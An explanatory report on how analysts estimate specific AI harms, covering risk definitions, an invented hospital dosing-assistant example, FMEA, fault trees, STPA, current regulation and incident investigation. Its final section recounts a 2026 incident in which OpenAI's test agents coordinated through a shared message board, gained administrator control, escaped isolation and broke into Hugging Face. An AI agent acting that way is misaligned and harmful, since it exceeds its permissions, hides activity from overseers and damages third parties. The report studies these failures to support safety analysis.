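# Estimating how specific AI harms happen and how likely they are

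## What it means to estimate a specific AI harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer medical questions, write software and operate computers with little supervision, and each of these uses can hurt someone. Estimating a specific AI harm means choosing one such injury or loss, working out the events that would lead to it, and quantifying how often it would happen and how bad it would be. The practice is new in AI, and most of its methods come from nuclear and aviation engineering, medical trials and forecasting. Companies, regulators and independent researchers want these estimates to help them decide, for example, whether to release a system or which safeguard to fund first.

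### Harm, hazard and pathway

People use "risk" in everyday speech to mean several different things. A harm is actual damage to people, property or institutions, such as a patient's kidney failure or a hospital network being out of service for a week. A hazard is a source of possible harm. In AI, the hazard may be a capability (the system can find flaws in software), a tendency (it states guesses with confidence) or a way of deploying the system (nobody reads its output before it takes effect). A pathway is the chain of causes and events that leads from a hazard to a harm.

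*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates the difference between hazard and risk with an ocean crossing. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on a liner. Kaplan and Garrick expressed risk symbolically as hazard divided by safeguards, and concluded that people can make a risk as small as they like by adding safeguards but can never bring it to zero. They counted awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is safer than one who does not.

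Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, carry these ideas over to AI. They divide the work into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from hazard to harm, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. Neither half suffices in their view, because numbers without scenarios leave parts of the picture out, and scenarios without numbers cannot settle a trade-off. A pathway written so that someone can calculate a probability and a size of harm from it is a risk model. (The "model" here is a calculation, and has nothing to do with an AI model such as the one behind a chatbot.)

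### Three questions

Kaplan and Garrick reduced the analysis of any risk to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The analyst answers with a list in which every line holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk *R* is then the whole list of *N* lines:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

A simpler, widely used definition of risk, given in TU Delft's engineering textbook *Definition of Risk*, is the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences, which yields an expected loss per year. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading. An event with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people has the same expected loss, one death a year, as an event that kills exactly one person every year, but few people would treat them as the same problem. Kaplan and Garrick preferred "probability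 *and* consequence", and a curve instead of a single number. The curve gives, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. The expected value still works well when harms are frequent and of similar size, but it leaves out the most when one event could be enormous.

Nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Critics raised this objection to a famous study of nuclear reactors. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that such lists are incomplete, but rejected the conclusion that reactors should not go ahead. The alternatives to reactors also have unlisted scenarios, so incompleteness alone cannot favour one choice over another. Kaplan and Garrick also proposed adding an "other" category to the list, with its own probability. The fact that nothing in that category has happened yet is always some evidence about its probability, and this evidence is stronger the longer people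 have been watching. It should count for a good deal with a technology that has run for decades in much the same form, but for rather little with an AI system released last month.

Answering the second question requires a definition of probability. Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. To set the scale, they imagined drawing from a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone who is as confident that an event will happen as that they will draw number 632 or lower gives the event a probability of 0.632. On this definition, an analyst can state a probability for something that has never occurred. AI estimates usually combine frequencies with degrees of belief. For example, a hospital can count how often an assistant gets a dose wrong, but an analyst has to judge how often a particular criminal group will try a new chatbot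 next year.

### A worked example: the hospital assistant

The following example and its figures are invented. A group of hospitals uses an AI assistant to answer clinicians' questions about drug doses. The harm being estimated is serious injury to a patient from a wrong dose, and the pathway to it has four steps.

| Step in the pathway | Invented figure | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant answers dosing questions | 1,000,000 a year | 1,000,000 answers |
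| An answer is dangerously wrong | 1 in 2,000 | 500 dangerous answers |
| The clinician misses the error | 1 in 10 of those | 50 missed errors |
| The missed error seriously harms a patient | 1 in 5 of those | 10 serious harms |

The million questions are the exposure, the number of times the failure could happen. If the hospitals used the assistant twice as much and nothing else changed, the estimate would rise to 20 serious harms, even though the assistant would be no worse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) expresses AI risks in the same general form, as how often the chain of events starts, times the probability that it runs to the end, times the size of the harm. Here the chain starts 1,000,000 times, has a 1 in 100,000 chance of running to the end (1/2,000 × 1/10 × 1/5), and harms one patient when it does.

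Each fraction applies only to the cases left after the previous step. The "1 in 10" must therefore be the share of *dangerous* errors that clinicians miss, and a hospital that measured how often its staff miss errors of any kind might get a quite different number. The estimate of 10 serious harms a year is an average, so a year with 7 or 14 would not show that the estimate was wrong.

Before clinicians had the assistant, they relied on memory and reference books, and patients still suffered dosing errors. The harm expected without the AI system is the baseline risk. Suppose it is 6 serious harms a year. The marginal risk is the harm expected with the system minus the baseline, here 10 − 6 = 4 serious harms a year. The subtraction is valid only if both figures cover the same patients, period and kind of injury.

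The baseline depends on the decision at hand. A hospital deciding whether to introduce the assistant compares it with having none. A hospital that already uses it and is considering an upgrade compares the new version with the old, so its baseline is 10 serious harms a year. If the new version made half as many dangerous errors and clinicians caught them equally often, the total would fall to 5. The marginal risk of the upgrade would then be minus 5, and the hospital would have one fewer serious harm a year than with no assistant. Murray and colleagues use the same comparison to study cyberattacks, first estimating the damage from attackers who make little or no use of AI and then how far AI raises it.

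### Capability scores and capability thresholds

Developers know far more about what their systems can do than about the damage the systems cause. Before a release, they run evaluations, which are scored sets of test tasks. On a test drawn from the questions the hospitals ask, the invented assistant would score 99.95 per cent if every answer that is not dangerously wrong counted as a pass. That score supplies one line of the table. Suppose a second group of hospitals asked just as many questions but had overworked staff who missed half of the dangerous answers. The assistant's score would be the same there, but the estimate would be 50 serious harms a year instead of 10.

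Touzet and colleagues treat a capability score as an input to a risk model, which should produce a likelihood and an amount of harm. Scores leave out who would misuse a system, whom they would target and which steps they would still have to manage without help. A score can also make a system look safer than it is because, as Murray and colleagues note, a capability may be of little concern alone but of much more concern in combination with another.

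Many company safety policies nevertheless rest on capability thresholds, which are rules of the form "if the model can do X, apply safeguard Y". These rules are practical because a developer can test for X in a laboratory before anybody has come to harm, and can prepare Y in advance. But they include no estimate of how much harm to expect, before or after the safeguard. Suppose the hospitals require a pharmacist to review the assistant's answers if it can recommend doses of high-risk drugs. They could comply with this rule equally well and get very different results. If the pharmacists catch 40 of the 50 errors that clinicians miss, serious harms fall from 10 to 2. If they tend to overlook the same errors as the clinicians and catch only 5 of the 50, serious harms fall only to 9.

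Murray and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer can compare its calculated failure rate with that limit and see how much a second hydraulic system helps. Murray, Touzet and most of their co-authors work at SaferAI, an organisation that develops quantitative risk models, so they have a stake in the approach. They acknowledge its main weakness, that there is still little data connecting realised harms to AI use, which makes their risk models hard to validate.

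### How nuclear safety came to calculate risk

Nuclear regulators also once worked without such figures. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes early reactor safety as resting on a "conservative, qualitative philosophy", while the search for accident probabilities continued for decades. In the meantime, according to a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) passage reproduced in a University of Idaho textbook, the rules drew on experience, test results and expert judgment, with generous engineering margins and several layers of defence. Engineers could check whether a plant met these requirements, but they could not say how likely a serious accident was at a plant that met them all.

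The turning point was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975), which assessed accident risks at American commercial nuclear plants. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts with an unwanted result, such as damage to the reactor core, and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. An event tree starts with a first mishap, such as a loss of cooling water, and works forwards, branching at each safety system according to whether that system works. The hospital calculation is a single branch of an event tree. With these methods, analysts could estimate the probability of each small event separately and combine the results into a probability for an accident that had never happened.

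The NRC later withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, but the study had identified the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island in 1979, as the NRC's historian recounts (Wellock, in *The Reactor Safety Study*). Despite the dispute, other industries adopted the method. It is harder to apply to AI because the classical version assumes that engineers can identify most failure modes (the ways a part or system can go wrong) in advance. Jackson and colleagues doubt that this holds for large language models, which work in open-ended settings, produce outputs through opaque processes and can fail in ways that hide the error.

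### What current rules require

Lawmakers have begun to demand risk assessments from AI developers without settling how to do them. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code spells those duties out. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed the part on safety and security.

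That part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, comes close to covering the three questions. For each "systemic risk", signatories commit to developing scenarios, modelling the risk from them, and estimating the probability and severity of harm. They can choose the form of the estimate, such as a percentage range set against a range of damage in euros, or a single word like "moderate". Signatories must also sort each of the main risks into tiers to judge whether it is acceptable. They must define the tiers by what the model can do, and may add risk estimates to the definition. The methods must be "at least state-of-the-art", but Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define the phrase and that experts do not agree on what it would mean for risk modelling.

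California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill's approach as "very light-touch", relying mainly on transparency. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they apply safeguards. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

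The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", and gives no figure for likelihood or method of calculating it. The definition excludes risks from information that a model outputs if people could find it in substantially similar form from a public source other than such a model. This exclusion resembles a marginal-risk test, so it gives developers some reason to ask what their model adds, at least where information is concerned.

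### Pathways and general arguments

Tracing a pathway means naming one harm, setting out the steps that lead to it and looking for evidence on each. The conclusion covers that harm under the stated conditions. A general argument about AI risk starts instead from broad premises, such as what very capable systems would tend to do or how well people could control them, and reaches an alarming or reassuring conclusion about AI as a whole without data on any particular pathway. Jackson and colleagues trace the study of catastrophic AI risk back to conceptual work of this sort, and describe more recent work that names actors, capabilities and pathways but mostly attaches no probabilities to them. Critics of a pathway estimate can dispute a step, its figure or the omission of another route to the same harm, while critics of a general argument dispute a premise or the inference from it.

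## Defining the harm and finding the pathways to it

Two analysts can study the same AI hospital assistant without error and still reach different estimates if one counts every patient who falls ill after a wrong dose and the other counts only deaths and permanent injuries. The work therefore starts with a written definition of the harm. Engineers have several methods for then finding the pathways to it, and each method tends to miss some of them.

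### What a definition has to settle

The harm in the hospital example, "serious injury to a patient from a wrong dose", is loosely defined. A more usable definition would count the inpatients in the group's hospitals who, in one calendar year, die, suffer permanent injury or need intensive care within 30 days of a wrong dose that a clinician took from the assistant in good faith. It would compare that count with the number who suffer the same outcomes from wrong doses when clinicians have only memory and reference books. This definition specifies the outcome and its threshold, the population, the period, the actor and the comparison case. Because it covers only clinicians acting in good faith, deliberate poisoning is a separate harm.

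Changing any of these changes the estimate. In the worked example, clinicians miss 50 dangerous errors a year, and 10 of those cause serious harm. Suppose another 15 make patients ill for a day or two and the remaining 25 have no noticeable effect. If the analyst lowers the threshold to any illness, the estimate rises from 10 to 25, even though the assistant and the staff haven't changed.

A precise definition can also reveal that nobody has the data. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) includes a precise question about financial firms with 1,000 or more employees: of those that suffer AI-enabled cyberattacks, how many have a data breach as a result in a calendar year? No public source had complete figures. A language model searched the OECD's collection of AI incidents and found three full matches in one period and four in another. Verizon's 2026 report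 on data breaches attributed 50 to large organisations, but that count covers breaches in general. If the question had been as vague as "how much does AI help hackers?", either source's figures might have been mistaken for an answer.

Much larger harms need the same care. In 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published a "pre-mortem", an exercise in which people suppose that a disaster has already happened and work out how it came about. They chose a major AI-enabled terrorist attack, which they defined as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the co-author Stephen Casper explained that some frontier AI laws use the same thresholds. California's is one of them. Sharing a threshold with the law helps researchers and regulators discuss the same events,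 but the threshold is still a convention, since an attack with 49 victims is no less worth preventing than one with 51.

The definition specifies the outcome, the threshold and the kind of actor, so it excludes an accident that killed 500 people. It does not specify the period or the comparison case. When the interviewer asked how close such an attack was, Casper spoke of credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now", but gave no probability. "AI-enabled" is also vague, since it could cover both an attacker who would have failed without the model and one who would have succeeded anyway but used it to save a few hours of reading. Anyone building a risk model from the pre-mortem would have to add these details. The pre-mortem does narrow the search for pathways, because Casper expects the model in such an attack to be either a poorly safeguarded one that its developer runs or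 an open-weight one, which anyone can download and modify.

Severity thresholds influence which harms get studied. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* traces what happened to persuasion in OpenAI's safety framework. In December 2023, persuasion was one of four tracked categories, rated on its own scale from low to critical. In April 2025, OpenAI limited the framework to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and dropped persuasion because it did not fit. In May 2026, OpenAI covered much of the same ground again as "harmful manipulation", in a document it wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements. The essay finds little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in between. It lists severity, measurability, auditability and competitive cost as four filters that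 determine which risks companies keep in their own frameworks.

Analysts can test a definition on real cases before they rely on it. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes such a test on ten incidents. The researchers then varied single features, such as the number of countries affected, to find when an incident's classification changed. The hospitals could test their definition on awkward cases, such as a clinician misreading a correct answer, or the assistant calculating correctly from a wrong weight in the patient's record. If two reviewers disagree about whether a case counts, the definition needs another clause.

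### Choosing scenarios from a large space

The hospital example concerns one tool in one setting, but "economic damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks" covers thousands of possible scenarios, too many to model them all. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a SaferAI report (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), therefore describes every attack along three dimensions: who attacks, whom they attack and how.

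They classified actors on an existing five-level scale that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. They took American and British lists of critical sectors and sorted the targets into four groups, such as organisations with money or valuable data, and operators of critical infrastructure. They began with a published list of attack types, but entries such as "phishing" described only one step, so they worked with cybersecurity experts to define whole attacks. With five levels of actor and four target groups, even six types of attack would give 120 combinations.

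They reduced these to nine by favouring kinds of attack that had happened before, removing unrealistic ones, keeping only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, and merging near-duplicates. The nine range from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by states. Two pairs of scenarios differ mainly in the size of the target, which lets the researchers examine whether AI helps attackers move up to larger, better-defended targets.

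Each of these rules limits what can be concluded from the results. The preference for prevalent attacks works against attacks that only AI makes possible, because they have no history. The realism rule removed hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure because they generally cannot do it, but whether AI will change that is one of the things people most want to know. The researchers kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers, so the nine scenarios cannot be used to estimate how much AI raises cyber risk on average. They also measured all harm in dollars, while acknowledging that cyberattacks can cause psychological harm and even deaths. The sum of the nine is not the total harm from AI-enabled hacking, because it leaves out everything the selection removed.

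### Failure mode and effects analysis

Once the harm is defined and a scenario chosen, the analyst can look for pathways using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which works upwards from the parts of a system. The analyst lists the parts, writes down how each could fail, and traces the effect of each failure on the whole system. Each failure mode is then scored, usually from 1 to 10, on severity, occurrence and detection. Severity is how bad the effect would be, occurrence is how often the failure happens, and detection is how easily the failure gets past existing checks, so a 10 means nobody would notice it. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and deals with the highest numbers first.

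The table splits the assistant's 500 dangerous answers a year among three invented failure modes. Each extra point on its occurrence scale means a tenfold increase in frequency.

| Failure mode | Answers a year | Missed by clinicians | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose ten times too high | 50 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 |
| Weight in pounds treated as kilograms | 150 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 160 |
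| Normal dose despite failing kidneys | 300 | 40 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 280 |

Clinicians nearly always catch a dose ten times too high because it looks alarming. Of the 50 errors they miss, 40 are normal-looking doses for patients with failing kidneys. An analyst who started with the most dramatic accident might never have found this pathway.

Critics usually object to multiplying the scores because they are ranks, and a severity of 8 is not twice a severity of 4 in any measurable sense. Suppose an update made tenfold overdoses, the most lethal error, ten times as common. The occurrence score would go from 4 to 5 and the product from 80 to 100, so the failure would stay at the bottom of the list. A rare, deadly failure (10 × 2 × 4) and a constant nuisance (2 × 10 × 4) can also have the same product, 80. Teams can avoid some of these problems by ranking on severity first. They can avoid more of them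 by using real frequencies, as in the hospital calculation, but they often use scores because they don't have frequencies.

FMEA also covers one failure per row, on the assumption that everything else is working, so it is easy to miss accidents that need two or three things to go wrong together.

### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree shows how combinations of events can lead to a harm. The hospital's tree has "a dangerous dose reaches the patient" at the top, and gates connect this event to its causes. An AND gate means that all the events it joins must happen, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

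Take the version of the hospital where a pharmacist reviews the assistant's answers. A dangerous dose gets through only if the assistant gives a wrong dose, the clinician misses it *and* the pharmacist misses it, so the patient seems to have two separate protections. Now suppose that the assistant takes its doses from the hospital's drug database, and that the clinician and the pharmacist check doses against the same database. Let M be a mistake by the assistant itself, C and P lapses by the clinician and the pharmacist, and D a wrong entry in the database. Each of the three conditions can now come about in two ways, and the top event T is:

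T = (M or D) and (C or D) and (P or D)

If D is true, all three brackets are true at once. If D is false, only M, C and P are left. The expression therefore simplifies to:

T = D or (M and C and P)

Engineers call {D} and {M, C, P} the minimal cut sets of the tree. A cut set is a group of events that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if every member is necessary. {D, M} would also cause the accident, but it is not minimal because D alone is enough. A minimal cut set with only one member, such as {D}, deserves immediate attention. A wrong database entry is a common cause of failure for the assistant and both human checks, so neither check protects the patient from it. An FMEA team might well have listed the wrong entry but given it a reassuring detection score because two people check every dose.

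In their cyber work, Murray and colleagues considered attack trees, which apply similar logic to an intruder's options. They decided against them because networks vary too much for a tree of one typical network to represent the rest, data at that level of detail is sparse, and experts would have had to supply too many estimates. They instead used MITRE ATT&CK, a public framework that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, and modelled each attack as a set of tactics that must all succeed. They also added a third kind of gate, CHOICE, for tactics where any of several techniques would suffice but the attacker can try only one. If two independent techniques each work half the time, an attacker succeeds three times in four under OR but only half the time under CHOICE. The researchers acknowledge that their model simplifies attacks, since it treats each tactic as either succeeding or failing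 and leaves out tactics that help an attack but aren't essential to it.

A fault tree explains one harm but shows little about the order of events, which an event tree does show. Suppose the first mishap is a dangerous answer. The clinician may catch the error. If not, the pharmacist may, and if the pharmacist misses it too, a nurse may notice the patient's symptoms in time or too late. Each route through the branches has its own ending, which may be a near miss, a day's illness or a permanent injury. The ending also depends on timing, since a nurse who notices after an hour can stop the drip, but after ten hours it may be too late to save the kidneys.

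The analyst must also consider how each branch depends on the ones before it. A pharmacist may catch most of the assistant's arithmetic errors, but if the clinician missed an error because the database agreed with it, the pharmacist will almost certainly miss it too. An event tree also doesn't explain why the first mishap happened, so analysts often combine the two methods, using the event tree for the sequence and a fault tree under each branch to explain how that safeguard could fail.

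### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

FMEA, fault trees and event trees are designed to find component failures and human errors. In the engineer Nancy Leveson's accident theory, however, most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin when components that each work as designed interact unsafely (as summarised in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026). Leveson and Thomas built System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on that theory. STPA treats safety as a problem of control, in which people and machines give instructions, receive feedback and act on their model of the situation.

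The analysis has four stages. First, the analyst names the unacceptable losses and the states of the system that could lead to them. STPA calls these states "hazards", a narrower use of the word than this report's. Second, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. In the hospital, managers set rules for clinicians, clinicians order doses, the assistant influences those orders, and blood tests provide feedback. Third, the analyst takes each control action and considers four ways it could be unsafe. The table does this for one action, "the assistant recommends a dose".

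| Type of unsafe control action | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|
| Not provided when needed | The assistant returns no dose for an urgent antidote, and the clinician no longer knows it by heart |
| Provided, and unsafe | It recommends a standard dose for a patient with failing kidneys |
| Wrong time or wrong order | It recommends a dose before the latest blood test arrives |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It renews a daily dose after the treatment should have ended |

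In the last stage, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could come about. Suppose the unsafe action is giving a dose before the blood test results are back. The patient's kidneys have begun to fail overnight. The laboratory takes its usual two hours to return results, but the clinician follows a hospital rule to order the drug within 30 minutes. The assistant calculates the dose correctly from the most recent result on file, which is from yesterday. No part has malfunctioned and nobody has broken a rule, so this accident would have no obvious place in an FMEA table or a fault tree. The analyst can turn the finding into a requirement, such as one that the assistant display the age of the blood test and withhold a dose of certain drugs if the test is more than six hours old.

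STPA uncovers pathways to harm but does not give their probabilities, so anyone estimating likelihood needs numbers from another source. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which considers FMEA and STPA for the same text-to-image model development process, notes that STPA does not focus on likelihood or on specific points of failure.

### What the methods have found in AI systems

The published studies closest to the hospital assistant are in *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024). The researchers applied STPA to a system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an algorithm that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The four stages were usable in all three cases, although the researchers had to adapt them.

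One adaptation concerned who controls whom. The sepsis warning system officially gives advice, and a clinician decides. But if a hospital requires doctors to use it, the system begins to constrain their decisions and becomes a controller in practice. The dosing assistant could also become a controller if managers began to question every departure from its advice. The accident would then involve a rule about staff as much as a software error, and testing the assistant alone would not reveal the rule's role.

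The researchers also found that feedback was missing between the people who assemble data and those who later train models on it, and that users misunderstood how a system works. They added a type of scenario they consider specific to AI, in which an update, retraining or wider use changes what a system does faster than its safeguards change. This gives the hospitals a reason to repeat the analysis when the supplier replaces the underlying model, even if the screen looks the same.

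These are case studies, and their depth depended on access. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. For the sepsis system, she relied mainly on a preliminary meeting and a published article. She carried out all three analyses, which were then checked against the literature and by experts and her co-authors. The study therefore shows that people can use STPA on AI systems, but not that two teams would find the same things.

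In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to the most advanced AI models. According to his review, their developers identify hazards through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, and describe no systematic procedure. He examined a published outline of a safety argument for an AI agent that works inside an AI company, and found technical, human and organisational causes of harm that the outline did not make explicit. For example, staff might notice a serious problem but delay shutting the agent down because of pressure to finish a project.

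Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. The comparison is weak, as he partly concedes, because the outline was not meant to be exhaustive and other systematic methods might have found the same causes. He also cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is encouraging for so little labour, but the judgement was made in hindsight. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) goes further and reports that STPA is often considered to cover every cause that the classical reliability methods cover, and more. This is plausible in principle, because a broken part is one reason why a control action goes wrong. But a particular team using STPA might still miss the pounds-and-kilograms error, which an FMEA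 would have led them to directly.

Narrower systems allow firmer results. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to a calendar agent that can list and change events and send emails. In its example, the agent moves a work meeting because it clashes with a user's medical appointment, and mentions the nature of the appointment in its email to colleagues. Each tool works as intended, but using them in sequence causes harm. The researchers listed the people affected, what each of them values and how they could lose it, and derived rules such as one against sending a recipient details that are private to someone else. They then built a formal model of the system and used software to search it for violations. The search quickly found leaks when the model lacked the rules, but found none within its limits once they were added. This result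 applies to the formal model, and the researchers had not yet built the enforcement into a working agent.

STPA takes a lot of work, and several groups now have language models do part of it. Tetteh and colleagues built a tool that creates an empty slot for each of the four types of unsafe control action, for every action of every controller. The model must fill each slot or explain why that type does not apply, so none is skipped. In tests with models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. But the same language model also writes the list of controllers, with no such structure to guide it, and if it leaves one out, the tool does not analyze that controller's actions.

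In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to adapt the whole nuclear-style procedure, including its numbers. Engineers can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers, but the researchers argue that a modern AI model can't be divided into components with known failure rates. It can also fail in ways that no diagram shows. They compare assessing such a model to modelling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

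Their framework therefore begins with what they call aspects of the system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and what its surroundings allow it to do. Assessors work through a taxonomy of these aspects and look for hazards in each. For example, the hospital assistant can write to patient records, so they might consider the hazard of an altered allergy note, which someone who asked only about wrong answers would miss. They then trace pathways from the aspects of the system to harms to society, and from those harms back to the aspects, and record the assumptions behind every estimate.

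Assessors state likelihood and severity in broad bands, typically a factor of ten wide. For the tenfold overdose, they would write "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 answers" rather than the 1 in 20,000 that the invented figures imply. These bands are as coarse as FMEA occurrence scores, but they keep their units, so they avoid the multiplication problem. The framework comes as a workbook that combines the estimates into a report card. However, it depends heavily on its taxonomy, because a hazard that belongs to no listed aspect is as easy to miss as a failure mode that belongs to no listed part.

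### Systems without a complete list of failures

All these methods therefore face the objection that a general-purpose system can do too many things, in too many settings, for anyone to list every way it might fail. Some researchers who use the methods make similar points. Rismani and colleagues say the types of scenario they found are not exhaustive, and Doshi and colleagues chose a calendar agent because the scope of general-purpose agents makes precise safety requirements hard to write. A breach in July 2026 also supports the objection. OpenAI's agents broke out of a safety test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* points out that the test's design did not account for the path that made the breach possible.

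The objection is strongest against a claim to have assessed a whole system and weaker against an estimate of one defined harm, because many different failures must pass through the same few points to cause that harm. The assistant could produce a wrong dose for countless reasons, but a wrong dose can reach a patient only if somebody orders it or departs from a correct order. Those two branches cover every case, although the list of causes under each will never be complete. An infusion pump that refuses any dose above a fixed maximum will stop a tenfold overdose whether or not anyone foresaw its cause. Doshi and colleagues rely on the same idea when they enforce rules where the agent calls a tool, not inside the model. But a rule stops only the errors it covers, so the pump would let through a normal dose for a patient with failing kidneys, which is the error that clinicians miss most often.

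Some harms have no such narrow passage. Millions of people can use a general-purpose model for purposes its developer never considered, and a capable agent may look for a way around whatever blocks it. In those cases, the sum of the figures for the listed pathways, if they are right, is only a minimum for the harm's likelihood, so a small sum is poor evidence of safety.

Unlisted failures can also distort a comparison with a baseline. Kaplan and Garrick pointed out that the alternatives to reactors have unlisted scenarios too. But hospitals have used reference books for generations and have probably met most of the ways they fail, whereas the assistant is new. Suppose the listed failures cause 10 serious harms a year with the assistant and 6 without it, and unlisted failures add 3 and 0.5. The true marginal risk is then 13 minus 6.5, or 6.5 serious harms a year, but an analyst who used only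 the lists would report 4.

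## Learning how failures happen from incidents and experiments

Analysts using FMEA, fault trees or STPA start from a system and work out how it could fail, while an incident investigator starts from a failure that has happened and works back to its causes. The investigator's findings can correct an analyst's list of pathways, because real accidents often happen in ways that nobody had written down. But the investigator also has to judge what would have happened if one thing had been different. A single event cannot settle that, though experiments can come closer.

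### From an event to a mechanism

Suppose that the accident in the STPA example happened, and a dose based on the previous day's blood test injured a patient. The investigator first builds a timeline from records made on the day of the accident, which show, for example, when the laboratory received the blood sample, what the assistant displayed and who ordered the drug. The investigator uses these records because people who know the outcome tend to remember the warning signs as clearer than they were. The investigator then lists the contributing conditions, which include the wait for the laboratory, the 30-minute rule and a screen that did not show the age of the last test.

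For each condition, the investigator asks whether the injury would have happened without it. If the screen had shown that the test was a day old, the clinician might have waited. In fault-tree terms, the investigator is looking for the minimal cut set that occurred. The question can mislead when two conditions were each enough to cause the harm. If the drug database and the patient's record each contained an error that would have caused the overdose on its own, correcting only one would not have prevented it, and a careless investigator would dismiss both. The answer is more reliable when the investigator has a comparison, such as a ward without the 30-minute rule.

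Near misses are events that went partway along the pathway to harm and then stopped. In the hospital example, 500 dangerous answers a year lead to 10 cases of serious harm, so there are 49 near misses for each case. Clinicians catch nine in ten of the dangerous answers, but an investigator who studied only the 10 cases of harm would see only errors they missed, and might conclude that their checks are useless.

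### The Hugging Face incident

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is unusually well documented. OpenAI published a technical report on it on August 26. METR, an outside organization that evaluates advanced AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. For this investigation, METR sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

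OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were meant to work in isolation from one another and from the internet. It left out safeguards that its public products have, in order to measure the agents' full ability. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from its side of the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The table, which draws mainly on OpenAI's account, begins two months earlier.

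| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Agents in training leave messages for one another in a shared internal service, and some reach the internet without permission | An internal team notices some of this activity |
| June 27 | An alert leads staff to agents using the service as a message board during ExploitGym | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
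| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity takes the service offline, and staff find that agents had gained administrator control | OpenAI rebuilds the service and resumes cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board | None |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off their access on July 13 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown AI model | OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer |
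| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack | OpenAI stops the test |

The first three rows are near misses. In July, OpenAI fixed the weakness that agents had used to gain administrator control but did not address why the agents were looking for weaknesses, and within days they had found another. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the agents' communication at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing several warnings and failing to act on them. That judgement is easier to make in hindsight, and a fair assessment of the on-call staff would also require knowing how many similar alerts came to nothing.

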